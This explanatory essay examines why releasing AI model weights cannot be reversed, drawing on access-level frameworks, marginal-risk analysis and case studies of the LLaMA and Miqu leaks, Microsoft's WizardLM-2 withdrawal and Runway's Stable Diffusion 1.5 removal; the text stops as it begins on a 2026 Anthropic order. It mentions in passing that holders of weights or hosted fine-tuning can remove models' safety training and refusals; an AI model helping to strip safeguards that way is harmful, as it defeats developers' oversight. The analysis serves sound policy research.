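# The irreversibility of releasing AI model weights, and what it means for access risk

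## Levels of access and the claim about weights

The weights of an artificial intelligence (AI) model are numbers, set during training, that determine how the model turns an input into an output. A large language model, the kind behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, has billions of them. Developers store the weights as files, and anyone with a copy of the files, suitable hardware and ordinary software can run the model.

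Some developers keep their weights private. Anthropic, for example, sells access to its Claude models through an app and an application programming interface (API), which lets other software send requests to the models. Other developers have let the public download the weights, as Meta did with Llama and the Chinese company DeepSeek did with R1. These are called open-weight models, whether or not the developer also publishes the training data and code. Most do not publish both, so "open source" is usually the wrong term.

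Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), in the second *International AI Safety Report*, call the release of model weights irreversible. So do Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024), in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*, although they found weak evidence for several of the feared misuses. People with quite different views of open models therefore accept that a developer cannot take back published weights, but they disagree about what this means for access risk, the risk that depends on who can use a model and on what terms.

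### A file that is also a tool

In *Structured Access*, Shevlane (2022) points out that a model is both information and a tool. People can inspect, copy and share the model file, and with the right computer they can use the model to draft an essay or sort social media posts. A developer can let people use the model without giving them the file, which Shevlane compares to giving someone a keycard that opens certain rooms of a building.

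Anyone who receives a copy of a model's weights gets the result of its training without paying for it. Kapoor and colleagues estimated that training the Llama 2 series would cost around $6 million at February 2024 cloud prices, and Bengio and colleagues put the cost for leading models in the hundreds of millions of dollars. A developer who hands over the weights cannot tell how many further copies people make.

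Developers have tried to share only part of the information, with poor results. Researchers at Microsoft, worried about offensive output, published a chatbot called DialoGPT without the last piece of code it needed to produce text. Shevlane points out that users either got no text at all or found substitute code online and had the full chatbot. He sees this as a general problem, because no amount of technical information lets people do only good things.

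His alternative, structured access, lets people interact with a model in controlled ways without receiving the model itself. It needs one set of controls on who may use the model and for what, and another on modification and reproduction, so that users can't get around the first set by altering the model or building their own version. His main example is GPT-3, an early language model that OpenAI offered only through its own interface. OpenAI allowed some uses, banned others such as spam, and judged sensitive ones case by case. It could also watch for violations and block the people responsible.

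### Six levels of access

Bucknall and Trager (2023), in *Structured Access for Third-Party Research on Frontier AI Models*, and Casper, Ezell and colleagues (2024), in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits*, classified the forms of access that outside researchers and auditors use. Combined with the ordinary ways of releasing a model, their categories give a scale of six levels, from the least access to the most:

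1. Text queries. The user sends a prompt and reads the answer. Auditors call this black-box access.
2. Output probabilities. A language model writes one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time, and before each one it computes how likely every candidate is. The user sees these figures as well as the text.
3. Fine-tuning through a service. The user uploads a small set of examples, and the host trains the model further on its own machines and serves the changed version. The user never receives the changed weights.
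4. Hosted inspection. The user examines the model's activations, which are the intermediate numbers that it computes while processing an input, and its gradients, which show how a small change in each weight would affect the result on some chosen measure. The weights stay with the host.
5. Weights for selected researchers. Approved people download a copy, usually on condition that they do not pass it on.
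6. Public weights. Anyone may download a copy.

The order is rough, since a host may offer fine-tuning and still hide the output probabilities. Also, a person who is allowed to download a model may not be able to run it. Solaiman, Bommasani and colleagues (2025) calculated in *Beyond Release* that Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, even in a compressed form, needs at least eight high-end graphics processors, which cost about $200,000, not including servers. Renting costs less at first, and some smaller models run on a personal computer. Hardware therefore limits who can use a model, but the developer does not control the hardware and cannot use it to exclude anyone.

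### The argument

A hosted model is available only while its host serves it, which gives the host three powers. The host can revoke access by closing an account or withdrawing the model. It can monitor use by recording requests and looking for signs of abuse. It can also patch the model or its safeguards, so that every user gets the changed version from the next request on.

Someone who holds the weights can run the model without a host. This one step on the scale of access permanently removes the developer's ability to cut that person off, see what they do, or make them install an update. Bengio and colleagues stress that the developer of an open-weight model may publish a fix but cannot guarantee that users adopt it. The holder can also make more copies and give them away, so recovering one copy would not restore the developer's control.

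A developer that publishes a model's weights loses control only over the copies that others hold. Toh and Jain (2026), who argue against publishing the weights of the most capable models, write in *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* that the developer loses its means of control "with respect to that copy". A company that also runs the model as a service can still ban customers from the service, though the ban matters less once those customers can download the same model.

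On the argument above, the step comes when selected researchers receive copies of the weights, one level before public release. Zhang (2026), in *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management*, instead places the critical boundary at the point where weights become publicly available. But a selected researcher with a copy can already run the model without the host, as anyone could after a public release, and the developer has only a contract and a record of who has copies. Shevlane warned that a selected group may not keep information to itself, and the weights of Meta's first LLaMA model spread beyond the approved researchers in March 2023.

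"For good" also needs some qualification. Sites where people publish models and code, such as Hugging Face and GitHub, can take a model down. Bengio and colleagues consider this a significant barrier to casual malicious users, though not to motivated ones. Kapoor and colleagues add that companies that run open models for paying customers know which models they run, so a developer could arrange some monitoring with them. Shevlane also describes technical methods, such as encrypting the weights so that a model performs well only with a secret key. A user without the key has the file but not a working model. He thought these methods were probably less secure than hosting the model, and they don't let the developer directly see how people use it.

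The argument is about losing control, and whether that loss leads to harm is a separate question. The loss matters only if the developer would have had reason to use that control. It is worrying because developers release models without knowing very well what people will do with them. A host that misjudges a model can correct the mistake after launch, but a developer that publishes weights has to rely on what it learned beforehand. Zhang cites the machine learning researcher David Krueger, who told the Canadian House of Commons in February 2026 that existing tests can show that an AI system is dangerous but cannot show that it is safe. If Krueger is right, testing before release is a weak substitute for being able to correct mistakes afterwards.

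### Depth and custody

The six levels combine depth, which is how much of the model's inner workings a person can study and alter, with custody, which is having one's own copy. Both rise along the scale, which can give the impression that deep access requires receiving the weights.

Auditors have good reasons to want more than black-box access, which only lets them query the model. Casper and colleagues (2024) argue that queries can reveal failures but can never show that none remain, because there are too many possible inputs. An auditor limited to queries also cannot test the model separately from the filters around it, or fine-tune it to find out whether it still has a harmful ability that it was trained to refuse to use. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) is more favorable to black-box access, treating it as the minimum for an informative audit and counting it as an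 advantage that such access avoids some of the risks of deeper access.

Those risks shrink if auditors can test a model thoroughly without holding a copy of its weights, and Casper and colleagues describe an arrangement that allows this. Under what they call "de facto white-box" access, an auditor can indirectly run any process on the model but cannot copy its parameters (another word for weights). In their comparison of techniques, auditors with this access can run the same ten kinds of test on the model itself as auditors with the full weights, including plain test questions, gradient-based attacks, study of internal mechanisms and fine-tuning. The only difference in the comparison is that auditors with the full weights can also copy the parameters.

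They suggest three ways of providing it, none of which requires the weights to leave the developer's machines. A developer can build a research API, perhaps with a mock model that auditors use to prepare tests, which the developer then runs on the real one. It can bring auditors on site, as nuclear facilities do with international inspectors. It can also bind auditors by contract, as in financial auditing.

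How well this works in practice is less certain. Interpretability research, which tries to explain how a model arrives at its output, needs the most access of any field that Bucknall and Trager examined. One researcher they interviewed thought such work might one day be possible through an API but said "it's not true yet". Another doubted that a host could allow it without revealing a good deal about the model's architecture. That was in October 2023, and a few months later Casper and colleagues still called the design of such interfaces an open research problem.

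Deep access can also gradually give a user possession of the weights. Casper and colleagues note that a developer could probably share a small subset of the weights without much danger, but that other values, such as the products of weights and activations, might let a user reconstruct the parameters. *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* (2024) lists as an open question how forms of access between black-box and white-box affect the risk of theft or duplication. *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI*, a Google-funded study by Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert (2026), treats model theft and the reconstruction of capabilities as separate risks of giving evaluators access. People who were never given access can also steal weights. Bengio and colleagues knew of no confirmed, publicly documented theft of model weights as of December 2025, but they cite research suggesting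 that AI data centres may not withstand the best-resourced attackers.

Even so, the jump seems to come when someone outside the developer holds a copy of the weights. A researcher who inspects activations on the host's machines has deep access to the model but could lose it tomorrow. A hobbyist who downloads the weights and only chats with the model uses it no differently from an ordinary customer, yet the developer can do nothing about that copy.

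Kapoor and colleagues object that developers who host closed models decide unilaterally what those models may and may not do. They see a benefit in open models because other people can decide differently. Shevlane concedes that structured access concentrates power, but he replies that people who download a model can use it as they like but gain no say over how others use it. He would rather have governments or independent bodies set the rules for access. This would address the concern about concentrated power only where such bodies exist and developers have to follow their rules.

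### Five properties and marginal risk

Kapoor and colleagues list five properties that set open models apart. Access is broader, since restrictions on who may download a model are hard to enforce. Users can customise the model much more freely. They can run and adapt it on their own hardware, without sending sensitive data to anyone. The developer cannot rescind access to existing copies. By default, the developer also cannot monitor or moderate use.

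The last two properties are that the developer can no longer revoke access or monitor use. The developer also loses the power to patch the model. The list does not include this separately, but it follows from customisation, because users who can retrain a model can also undo the developer's safety measures. The same properties also bring benefits. When a hospital runs a model on its own machines, the developer cannot see how it is used, which keeps patients' data private but also hides any misuse.

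Kapoor and colleagues define marginal risk as the extent to which open models raise the risk of intentional misuse beyond what closed models or older technologies, such as web search, already allow. Their method for assessing it has six steps. An analyst identifies the threat and who is likely to carry it out, describes the risk that exists without open models, describes the existing defences against it, presents evidence of the risk that open models add, estimates how easily society could defend itself against that added risk, and states the assumptions made. The team checked seven published studies of misuse against these steps and judged six of the studies incomplete.

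In their two worked examples, they judged the marginal risk low for automated searches for software vulnerabilities, partly because defenders can use the same tools, but considerable for fake sexual images of real people, because users had already adapted open image models to depict specific individuals and many such models run on a phone or laptop. Both judgements are about the models of early 2024, and the one on vulnerabilities in particular is now dated. In June 2026 Zhang cited Anthropic's decision not to release its Mythos model to the public because of cybersecurity concerns.

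Since nobody can recall a released model, each release permanently raises the baseline against which analysts measure the marginal risk of the next one. Bengio and colleagues warn that a series of releases, each with an acceptably small marginal risk, can add up to a substantial increase in total risk. Kapoor and colleagues acknowledge that their marginal-risk framework cannot account for risks that nobody has yet thought of, and those are the risks for which a developer would most want to be able to revoke access.

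### Three objections

Almost everyone agrees that model weights can't be withdrawn once they are published. Critics dispute the stronger claim that this makes releasing weights different in kind from every other form of access. They give three replies, each of which depends on facts about particular models.

Hosted models can also be misused or copied. Kapoor and colleagues caution against assuming that a closed release is safer, since users can remove safety training through a hosted fine-tuning service. Bucknall and Trager add that even plain text queries can spread a model's abilities, because people can train a cheaper model on its answers, which is called distillation. Toh and Jain respond that a provider can detect an attack through its own fine-tuning service and cut off the attacker, which no one can do with a downloaded copy. But providers may still miss attacks, and if they seldom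 notice misuse, or notice it too late, their three powers are much less useful than the argument assumes.

Harmful outputs are no easier to take back than weights, and Shevlane's remark that the donor of information cannot take it back applies to both. A fake image, for example, keeps circulating after the host closes the account of the person who made it. But the host can still refuse further requests, whereas someone who has downloaded the model can keep generating outputs for as long as they want. This difference matters a lot for a fraud that needs new messages every day, but little when a single answer is enough to do the damage.

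Finally, someone else may soon publish a comparable model. Bengio and colleagues estimate that the best closed models are less than a year ahead of the best open-weight ones on prominent benchmarks. If that gap holds, a developer that keeps its weights private only delays the spread of a given ability by some months. Bucknall and Trager still see value in delay, because it gives policymakers and civil society time to prepare safeguards. The argument also depends on other developers continuing to publish, and each of them can excuse its own release by pointing to the others.

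## The LLaMA leak of March 2023: research access that became public in a week

Meta initially gave the weights of its first LLaMA model only to selected researchers, the fifth of the six levels of access. A week later, someone put the files on the open internet. The model is weak by current standards, but records left by several of the people involved show in some detail what control Meta still had once strangers held copies.

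### A week of approved access

Meta announced LLaMA, a set of four language models with 7, 13, 33 and 65 billion parameters, on 24 February 2023. In *Introducing LLaMA* (2023), the company said that few researchers had the resources to train or run large models, and that this was holding back work on bias, toxicity and false statements. To "maintain integrity and prevent misuse", it offered the models under a noncommercial licence and said it would consider applicants from universities, governments, civil society and industry laboratories case by case. Fortune (2023) reported that Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, wrote the same day that the company was "committed to this open model of research".

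On Friday 3 March someone posted a torrent of the files on 4chan, an anonymous message board. People who download a torrent also share pieces of it with others, so a company has no central server to shut down. According to CyberScoop's *Powerful Meta large language model widely available online*, the link spread quickly, and someone filed a request on Meta's GitHub page to add it there. Hackaday (2023) noted on 22 March that people could still find the weights through that request. Matthew Di Ferrante, a machine learning engineer, told The Verge that he had compared the leaked files with the official version and that they matched (*Meta's powerful AI language model has leaked online*).

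The fullest first-hand account comes from Shawn Presser, an independent AI researcher who posts as shawwn (2023). While waiting for the torrent, which was going to take more than 16 hours, he looked through the partial files and found a working link to Meta's own servers. Presser concluded that Meta had sent this link to an approved applicant, who had then leaked the model and left the link in the torrent by accident. He publicized the link, and Meta shut it off within two hours. He started on a replacement, and about 90 minutes later he had copied all the files to a commercial storage service and changed his download script to fetch them from there. He assumed that thousands of people then got the model this way, though he had no count.

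Meta quickly disabled the download link, which was the one thing it still controlled. This did not affect the files people had already downloaded, and one of those people could replace the link before morning. Presser expected that Meta could find the source of the leak by checking the link against its list of approved applicants, but identifying the source would not have recovered the files.

### Statements and takedown notices

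Meta did not deny the leak. Vice's *Facebook's Powerful Large Language Model Leaks Online* quoted a statement in which the company conceded that "some have tried to circumvent the approval process" and defended its release strategy as a balance between responsibility and openness. Computing's *Meta's large language model LLaMA leaks online* reported that Meta would keep sharing LLaMA with approved researchers.

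Meanwhile, Meta tried to limit the spread. Vice reported an early takedown request against one user's repository, which was offline by the time the article appeared. It also reported that Clément Delangue, the head of Hugging Face, had warned against uploading the weights. On 20 March, a firm acting for Meta sent GitHub a *Notice of Claimed Infringement via Email* (2023), demanding that it remove Presser's repository and act against the account holder. GitHub applied the notice to the repository and all of other users' copies of it, 403 repositories in total.

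That number overstates what Meta achieved. An archived copy of Presser's project, *llama-dl*, contains a page of explanation and a short script that fetched the weights from elsewhere. GitHub had therefore removed several hundred sets of download instructions, but the weights stayed where they were. Presser had written on his project page that "The torrent isn't going anywhere".

Plagiarism Today's *3 Count*, summarising a later Business Insider report, says that GitHub restored the directions after a user contested the takedown, and that Meta apparently took no further legal action. Under GitHub's *Guide to Submitting a DMCA Counter Notice*, GitHub restores contested material after 10 to 14 days unless the copyright owner goes to court. It is also unsettled whether copyright protects model weights.

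A lawsuit might have kept the repository offline but would have changed little else. A takedown notice works on a company that hosts a file for others, and neither the torrent nor the copies on people's home disks had such a host. Kapoor and colleagues cite LLaMA as their example of a restriction on users that is hard to enforce.

Meta kept some legal hold over people who used the model openly. Willison observed that month, in *Large language models are having their Stable Diffusion moment*, that people who had the files might still not be allowed to build a commercial product on them. Presser gave his readers the same warning. The licence could therefore still restrain a company with customers and assets, but not an anonymous fraudster. Chris Meserole of the Brookings Institution, a think tank, told CyberScoop that the model was now "in the worst place of all", relatively closed to the public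 but open to any malicious actor who looked for it.

### What people built in the first weeks

At first it seemed that few people could use the leaked files, because they required expensive hardware and it was hard to get sensible text from the model. Stella Biderman, who directed the non-profit laboratory EleutherAI, told The Verge that computing power would be the "number one constraint", since most people did not own the hardware to run the largest version.

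The Verge published Biderman's comment on 8 March. Two days later a Bulgarian developer, Georgi Gerganov, released llama.cpp, a free program that ran LLaMA on an ordinary laptop. It relied on quantization, storing each weight with less precision. Seven billion weights take up 14 gigabytes at 16 bits each, but only 3.5 gigabytes at 4 bits each, with some loss of quality. By 14 March, Edwards (2023) reported in *You can now run a GPT-3-level AI model on your laptop* that LLaMA also ran on phones and the Raspberry Pi, a cheap hobbyist computer. Biderman had been talking about the 65-billion-weight version, which still needed far more memory. But a user quoted on Presser's page was running that version on a single rented graphics processor for about $1.50 an hour.

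Early users complained that LLaMA wrote badly, and Presser traced this partly to poor default settings in the code that Meta had supplied. He changed the settings and shared the result on 7 March. Meta had no way to correct the code for people with unofficial copies, but they could use Presser's version instead.

LLaMA was also a raw model, which continues whatever text it receives and has not been trained to answer questions or refuse them. That same month, researchers at Stanford fine-tuned it to answer questions using Self-Instruct, a method in which a language model writes the training examples. The resulting chatbot, Alpaca, came close to the performance of one of OpenAI's GPT-3.5 models at modest cost. At the end of March, a team from Berkeley and other universities released Vicuna, a version of LLaMA fine-tuned on conversations that people had shared from ChatGPT.

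The leak accounts for only part of this. University researchers were the people Meta had meant to approve, and they could probably have built Alpaca and Vicuna from official copies. Gerganov's program contained no weights and worked equally well with official ones. The leak allowed many more people to run the models at home without asking Meta. Some of the effects have lasted. Gerganov's company joined Hugging Face in February 2026, and in *ggml.ai joins Hugging Face to ensure the long-term progress of Local AI*, Willison (2026) found it hard to overstate Gerganov's influence on the use of models on private machines.

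Alpaca also gives a small example of a release that could be reversed. Stanford hosted a version online for the public to try, then took it down when it gave false and troubling answers and the costs rose.

### The senators' letter and Llama 2

On 6 June 2023 Richard Blumenthal and Josh Hawley, who led the US Senate's subcommittee on privacy, technology and the law, wrote to Zuckerberg about the leak. They thought Meta should have expected it, had put few protections in place, and had apparently made no meaningful assessment of what would happen if the model spread.

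In their letter, the senators acknowledged that outside researchers find flaws and that closed systems may entrench the largest firms. But they argued that a company that runs a model centrally can adapt it when people abuse it, whereas a model like LLaMA "will always be available to bad actors". As an example, they described a request for a note in which the writer pretends to be someone's son in need of money. ChatGPT refused the request, and LLaMA complied.

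They blamed Meta for this, but safety training would have helped less than they implied, because people with the Llama 2 weights soon trained away its refusals. Their questions were better than this criticism. They asked how many researchers Meta had approved, how it had vetted them, and what it had done to track the copies. They also asked whether Meta had considered giving researchers access through an API or a restricted environment on its own machines, the structured access Shevlane had proposed the year before.

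Six weeks later, on 18 July, Meta widened access with the release of Llama 2. Its download page offered the weights to "individuals, creators, researchers and businesses of all sizes". The weights still came with a licence, but no committee decided who counted as a researcher.

It is hard to tell whether the leak brought this about. Meta had favoured openness before March, and *Meta's large language model leak awakens debate* (Guzman, 2023) reported within days of the leak that the company would not give up its open research. The senators noted that Meta's chief AI scientist considered open models key to the company's commercial success. Meta may also have been pleased with the leak's results. An unsigned commentary that Manson quotes in notes on the episode called Meta the "one clear winner" because so many outsiders were now improving its architecture for free.

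The release of Llama 2 in July also makes the leak look less important. If Meta would have published a comparable model then anyway, the leak gave the public one about four and a half months early. The leak mattered much more if Meta published Llama 2 partly because restricting access to the first LLaMA had failed.

### Harm predicted and harm observed

Most of the predictions were about fraud. Jeffrey Ladish, a cybersecurity researcher, told people to expect "loads of personalized spam and phishing attempts". CyberScoop's article mentioned disinformation and malware, and the senators added harassment and invasions of privacy. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, worried more generally that nobody knew everything these models could do, so each widely distributed model was another chance for someone to discover a dangerous ability.

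There was much less evidence of actual misuse. In their letter, written three months after the leak, the senators cited two uses of LLaMA. People had used it to write profiles and automate conversations on the dating app Tinder, and Stanford had built Alpaca, which got things wrong. Neither is the kind of crime the senators warned about. Their evidence of serious harm came from other models. People had used Stable Diffusion, an image model with public weights, to make sexual images of real people, and ChatGPT, which OpenAI hosted, to produce malware, phishing and fraud.

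Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan, quoted in The Verge that March, said there did not seem to be any documented cases of the long-predicted wave of malicious use. They were talking about language models in general, and LLaMA had been public for only a few days. They did not count students cheating or websites filling up with AI-written text as malicious use, because the people responsible did not intend harm. Presser doubted that LLaMA would cause wide-scale harm. He wrote that people had called OpenAI's GPT-2 dangerous in 2019, and that four years later nobody cared about it.

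As far as anyone has documented, he was right about LLaMA. It is less clear how reassuring that is, because the leak also removed the most obvious way to find out. OpenAI could search its own records for people using ChatGPT to write scams. Meta had no records of what people did with LLaMA on their own computers, and a fraudulent email doesn't show which model was used to write it. When researchers linked to the Chinese military later built a chatbot on a Llama model, outsiders learned of it from the researchers' own paper. Counting documented cases will therefore tend to make open-weight models look safer than hosted ones.

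Still, the harm was probably small. LLaMA was roughly as good as GPT-3, a model from 2020, and anyone who wanted help with a phishing email could get better writing from ChatGPT by wording the request innocently. LLaMA's marginal risk, as Kapoor and colleagues use the term, was low because people could already get similar help elsewhere. That reasoning does not apply to a model that can do something harmful that no available model can.

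### The arithmetic of gated weights

The LLaMA leak could have happened even with careful vetting. A developer who sends weights to many people needs every one of them to keep the files safe, and with enough recipients, at least one is likely to fail even if each is very reliable.

Suppose that each recipient leaks with probability p, independently of the others. Each then keeps the files safe with probability 1 − p, and all n of them do so with probability (1 − p)^n. The chance of at least one leak is what remains:

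1 − (1 − p)^n

If p is 0.1%, meaning that 999 in 1,000 recipients can be trusted completely, the chance of a leak is about 1% with 10 recipients and 63% with 1,000. It passes 50% at 693 recipients.

| Chance that one recipient leaks | 10 recipients | 100 recipients | 1,000 recipients |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01% | 0.1% | 1% | 10% |
| 0.1% | 1% | 10% | 63% |
| 1% | 10% | 63% | over 99.9% |

These numbers are illustrative, since nobody has measured p and Meta's announcement does not give n. The table is more useful for showing how much a developer would have to trust recipients. To send weights to 1,000 people and keep the chance of a leak at 1%, the developer would have to believe that only about one in 100,000 such recipients would leak them. It is hard to see how an application form could show that an applicant is that unlikely to leak.

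The formula also treats p as fixed, though it surely depends on how much other people want the model. After LLaMA leaked, CyberScoop called it the most powerful language model available to the public, and that power was a good reason for somebody to leak it. If p is each recipient's chance of leaking the model in one year, the total risk keeps growing for as long as the recipients have the files. A hundred people with an annual p of 0.1% have about a 39% chance of at least one leak in five years.

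Real recipients don't fail independently either. If several keep their copies on the same badly secured university server, their leaks tend to happen together, which for a given p makes at least one leak less likely than the formula gives. In the extreme case, where either everyone leaks or nobody does, the chance is p. But a shared weakness usually raises p as well. If the developer's own download system also has a 2% chance of exposing the weights, the chance of a leak becomes 1 − 0.98 × (1 − p)^n. For 10 recipients and a p of 0.1%, that is about 3% instead of 1%, and choosing fewer or better recipients can't bring it below 2%.

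The same arithmetic applies to API keys, the secret codes that identify customers to a hosted service. With 1,000 customers, some key will probably leak. But the provider can cancel it, leaving the thief with only the answers already received. A leaked key can do damage until the provider notices, which may be too late, but no one can cancel leaked weights. Shutting off Meta's download link worked because the link, like a key, could be cancelled. Meta later made its Llama 3 links expire after 24 hours, which limits how long a stolen link works but doesn't affect copies already downloaded.

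### Miqu

Weights shared with a much smaller group can leak too. On or about 28 January 2024, a user called "Miqu Dev" posted a language model named miqu-1-70b on Hugging Face, and a link appeared on 4chan the same day. According to VentureBeat, people soon noticed that it took prompts in the format used by Mistral, a French AI company, and that it came close to GPT-4 on one benchmark. Some wondered whether Mistral had leaked it on purpose.

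Within days Arthur Mensch, Mistral's chief executive, said that an "over-enthusiastic employee" of an early-access customer had leaked an old model. Mistral had built it from Llama 2 to start work quickly with "a few selected customers". The leaked version was quantized and carried a watermark, a hidden mark that can help a developer recognise its own model or trace a copy. Mensch left a comment suggesting that the poster might consider attribution, but he did not ask Hugging Face to remove the files, and they were still up when VentureBeat's article appeared. By then another user had published an unquantized version.

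The model was valuable even if it was old. The Decoder reported early tests in which it matched or beat Mixtral, the best model Mistral had published. In some tests it also beat Mistral Medium, which the company kept for paying customers.

Mistral had sent the weights to a few companies, and an employee of one of them leaked them. The n in the formula should therefore count every person who can reach the files. If ten customers each give 20 employees access, n is 200, and at a p of 0.1% the chance of a leak is about 18%. Counting only the ten companies would give 1%. Mensch also said that Mistral had distributed the model "quite openly", so this was hardly a test of strict custody. The watermark did not prevent the leak, and at most it helped Mistral identify the copy afterwards.

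### Giving weights to vetted researchers

Two leaks do not show that every restricted release will fail, because people seldom hear about the releases that don't leak. Meta told Vice that it had shared earlier language models the same way as LLaMA, and Vice described LLaMA as the first proprietary model from a major technology firm to leak to the public, so the earlier models had presumably stayed restricted for a while. Vetting may work for years when a model has few recipients or when few other people want it.

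The two cases do undermine the idea that vetted release is a cautious first step in a staged release, which the developer can reverse if something goes wrong. Once the first approved applicant had LLaMA's files, Meta's ability to reverse the release depended on that person. Before sending out the first copy, a developer should ask whether it could accept the weights becoming public a week later. For LLaMA the answer was probably yes, judging by what Meta did in July. For a model with serious abilities in biology, for example, the answer might be no, and then the number of recipients matters more than how respectable they are. Giving such a model to ten people may be an acceptable risk even if giving it to a thousand approved applicants is not.

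Leaks also give developers a reason to keep later models on their own machines. Biderman told The Verge that the LLaMA leak would damage trust between companies and the academics they share their work with, and make people less willing to release things. Because of one applicant's decision, all the others, who had kept to the terms, might then find the next model available only through an API.

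## Withdrawing a model: WizardLM-2 in 2024 and Claude Fable 5 in 2026

Meta and Mistral lost control of weights they had meant to restrict. A developer may also publish a model on purpose and then want to withdraw it, as a Microsoft team did with the language model WizardLM-2 in April 2024 and Runway did with the image model Stable Diffusion 1.5 that August. In June 2026, Anthropic withdrew Claude Fable 5, a hosted model, because of a US government order. Microsoft and Anthropic both acted within hours, so speed does not explain why the outcomes were so different.

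### Half a day on Hugging Face

On 15 April 2024, researchers at Microsoft Research Asia announced WizardLM-2, a family of three language models. The team, which posts on Hugging Face as WizardLM, claimed that the largest came close to the GPT-4 models of the time. It published the weights of that model, WizardLM-2 8x22B, and of the smallest, WizardLM-2 7B, and promised to release the 70-billion-parameter model in the coming days.

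The weights then disappeared from Hugging Face. When a user there asked about this, the team apologised and said it had "accidentally missed" toxicity testing, which checks how readily a model produces content such as insults, threats and sexual material. The researchers had not released a model for months and did not know the new procedure. Microsoft's Deployment Safety Board had to approve every model before publication, according to a report by The Information quoted in Slashdot's *Microsoft Takes Down AI Model Published by Beijing-Based Researchers* (2024). The team said it would finish the test quickly and release the model again.

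404 Media's *Microsoft Deleted Its LLM Because It Didn't Get a Safety Test* reports that Microsoft deleted WizardLM-2 a few hours after its release. The ID of a post on X encodes when it was posted, and the IDs of the team's announcement and apology show that the two posts were about 13 hours apart. The weights were therefore public for roughly half a day at most.

By then several people had downloaded them and put them back on GitHub and Hugging Face. On 16 April, the day of the apology, the Hugging Face user alpindale republished the largest model as *WizardLM-2-8x22B*, with Microsoft's own description and a link to a copy of the 7B model. That upload was still online on 26 July 2026, with 9,808 downloads in the previous month. People could also use the model without downloading it. In May 2026 OpenRouter, a marketplace that passes requests on to companies that run models, still offered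 *WizardLM-2 8x22B* under Microsoft's name for $0.62 per million tokens.

Microsoft was in a weaker legal position than Meta had been when Meta sent takedown notices over LLaMA. The team had released both models under Apache 2.0, a standard open-source licence that lets anyone copy and redistribute the work and is irrevocable by its own terms. Microsoft might have argued that the team had no authority to grant the licence before the safety board approved the release. It declined to comment to 404 Media, and the copies stayed up.

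The withdrawal did work for the 70-billion-parameter model, because Microsoft had not yet uploaded it. In June 2026, the team's WizardLM account listed no public models.

The withdrawal affected users of the team's older models most. Clément Delangue of Hugging Face reported that the team had made all its models and datasets private, including earlier ones that together had over 100,000 downloads a month. Demonstrations that relied on them stopped working. The takedown inconvenienced people who used the official pages but had little effect on those who wanted WizardLM-2. The hosting company OctoAI, which had started serving WizardLM-2 almost immediately, saw a surge of interest from Reddit users who assumed the model must be toxic.

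OctoAI then had a partner company, Vijil, run the missing toxicity test. Vijil gave the model 9,900 provocative prompts and scored the answers in nine categories. OctoAI's *Toxicity test results for WizardLM-2 8x22B* reports an average pass rate of 98.3%, against 89.5% for the Mistral model that Microsoft had built it from. It also gives a total of 92.9% for Mixtral 8x7B Instruct, an older Mistral chat model, but that model's nine category scores in the same table average 98.5%. WizardLM-2 therefore scored about as well as a chat model already in wide use. OctoAI wanted customers for the model and Vijil sells such tests, but the results give no sign that Microsoft had released something dangerous.

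Copies of WizardLM-2 had already spread by the time Microsoft had the test result. Microsoft was lucky that the test found nothing bad, because the team could have done no more than it had already done.

### How fast a takedown would have to be

Delangue's figure allows a rough estimate of how quickly Microsoft would have needed to act. A hundred thousand downloads a month is about 140 an hour. Suppose that WizardLM-2 drew as many in its first hours, and that one downloader in 1,000 was willing to put it back online. Thirteen hours then give about 1,800 downloads and, on average, 1.8 people who republish the model. If they act independently, the chance of at least one is

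1 − e^(−1.8)

or a little over 80%. To get the chance below 10%, Microsoft would have had to remove the weights within about 45 minutes. Several people did in fact republish them, so one in 1,000 may well be too low.

Large files make withdrawing a model slightly more effective because they take longer to copy. WizardLM-2 8x22B has 141 billion parameters, which take up 282 gigabytes at 16 bits each. Downloading them over a home connection of 100 megabits per second takes more than six hours, compared with about 20 minutes for the 7B model. But someone with a rented server in a data centre can download even the large model in well under an hour, and one person with a copy is enough to keep it available after the withdrawal.

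Microsoft was also unusually well placed to act early, because the problem its team found was a skipped step, which it could notice without waiting for anything to go wrong. A developer that relies on reports of misuse will usually need days or weeks to learn that it has a reason to withdraw the model.

### Stable Diffusion 1.5

Runway may have withdrawn Stable Diffusion 1.5, a 2022 model, because its training data included links to sexually explicit images of children. That would be a more serious reason than Microsoft's, though Runway did not give it. David Thiel of the Stanford Internet Observatory reported in December 2023 that the links were in LAION, an index of online images and captions that developers had used to train Stable Diffusion and other image models. The non-profit behind LAION took the index offline immediately, according to ABC News' *Child abuse images removed from AI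 image-generator training source, researchers say*. Eight months later it released a version with more than 2,000 suspect links removed.

Cleaning the index did not change the models that developers had already trained on it. Thiel praised the new version but said the next step was to withdraw the "tainted models". Stanford had identified an older, lightly filtered version of Stable Diffusion as the most popular model for generating explicit imagery, and it was still easy to get. David Evan Harris, a researcher at the University of California, Berkeley, asked Runway why the model was still available. Days later, on 29 August 2024, Runway removed the model from Hugging Face, calling this a "planned deprecation" of research models it no longer maintained.

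Software that looked for the model at Runway's address stopped working. The next day a developer who posts as dn6 explained that programs would still run for anyone who had saved the files, and that everyone else could point them at another copy. Several copies were available. Comfy-Org's *Stable Diffusion v1.5*, an archive kept by the makers of a popular image-generation program, includes a file that they describe as hash-identical to Runway's, meaning that a fingerprint computed from its contents matches the original's. In November 2025, a community copy on Hugging Face showed a count of 2.36 million where the site normally displays downloads over the past month. Many of these were probably programs fetching the file automatically, which means that the model was still a standard component more than a year after Runway had removed it.

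Hugging Face could have taken down the copies on its own site, but not the files people had already downloaded.

### The order of 12 June 2026

Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on 9 June 2026. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), they share an underlying model. Fable 5 was for the public and had the strongest safeguards Anthropic had ever used. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went only to a small number of partners in Project Glasswing, a defensive cybersecurity programme.

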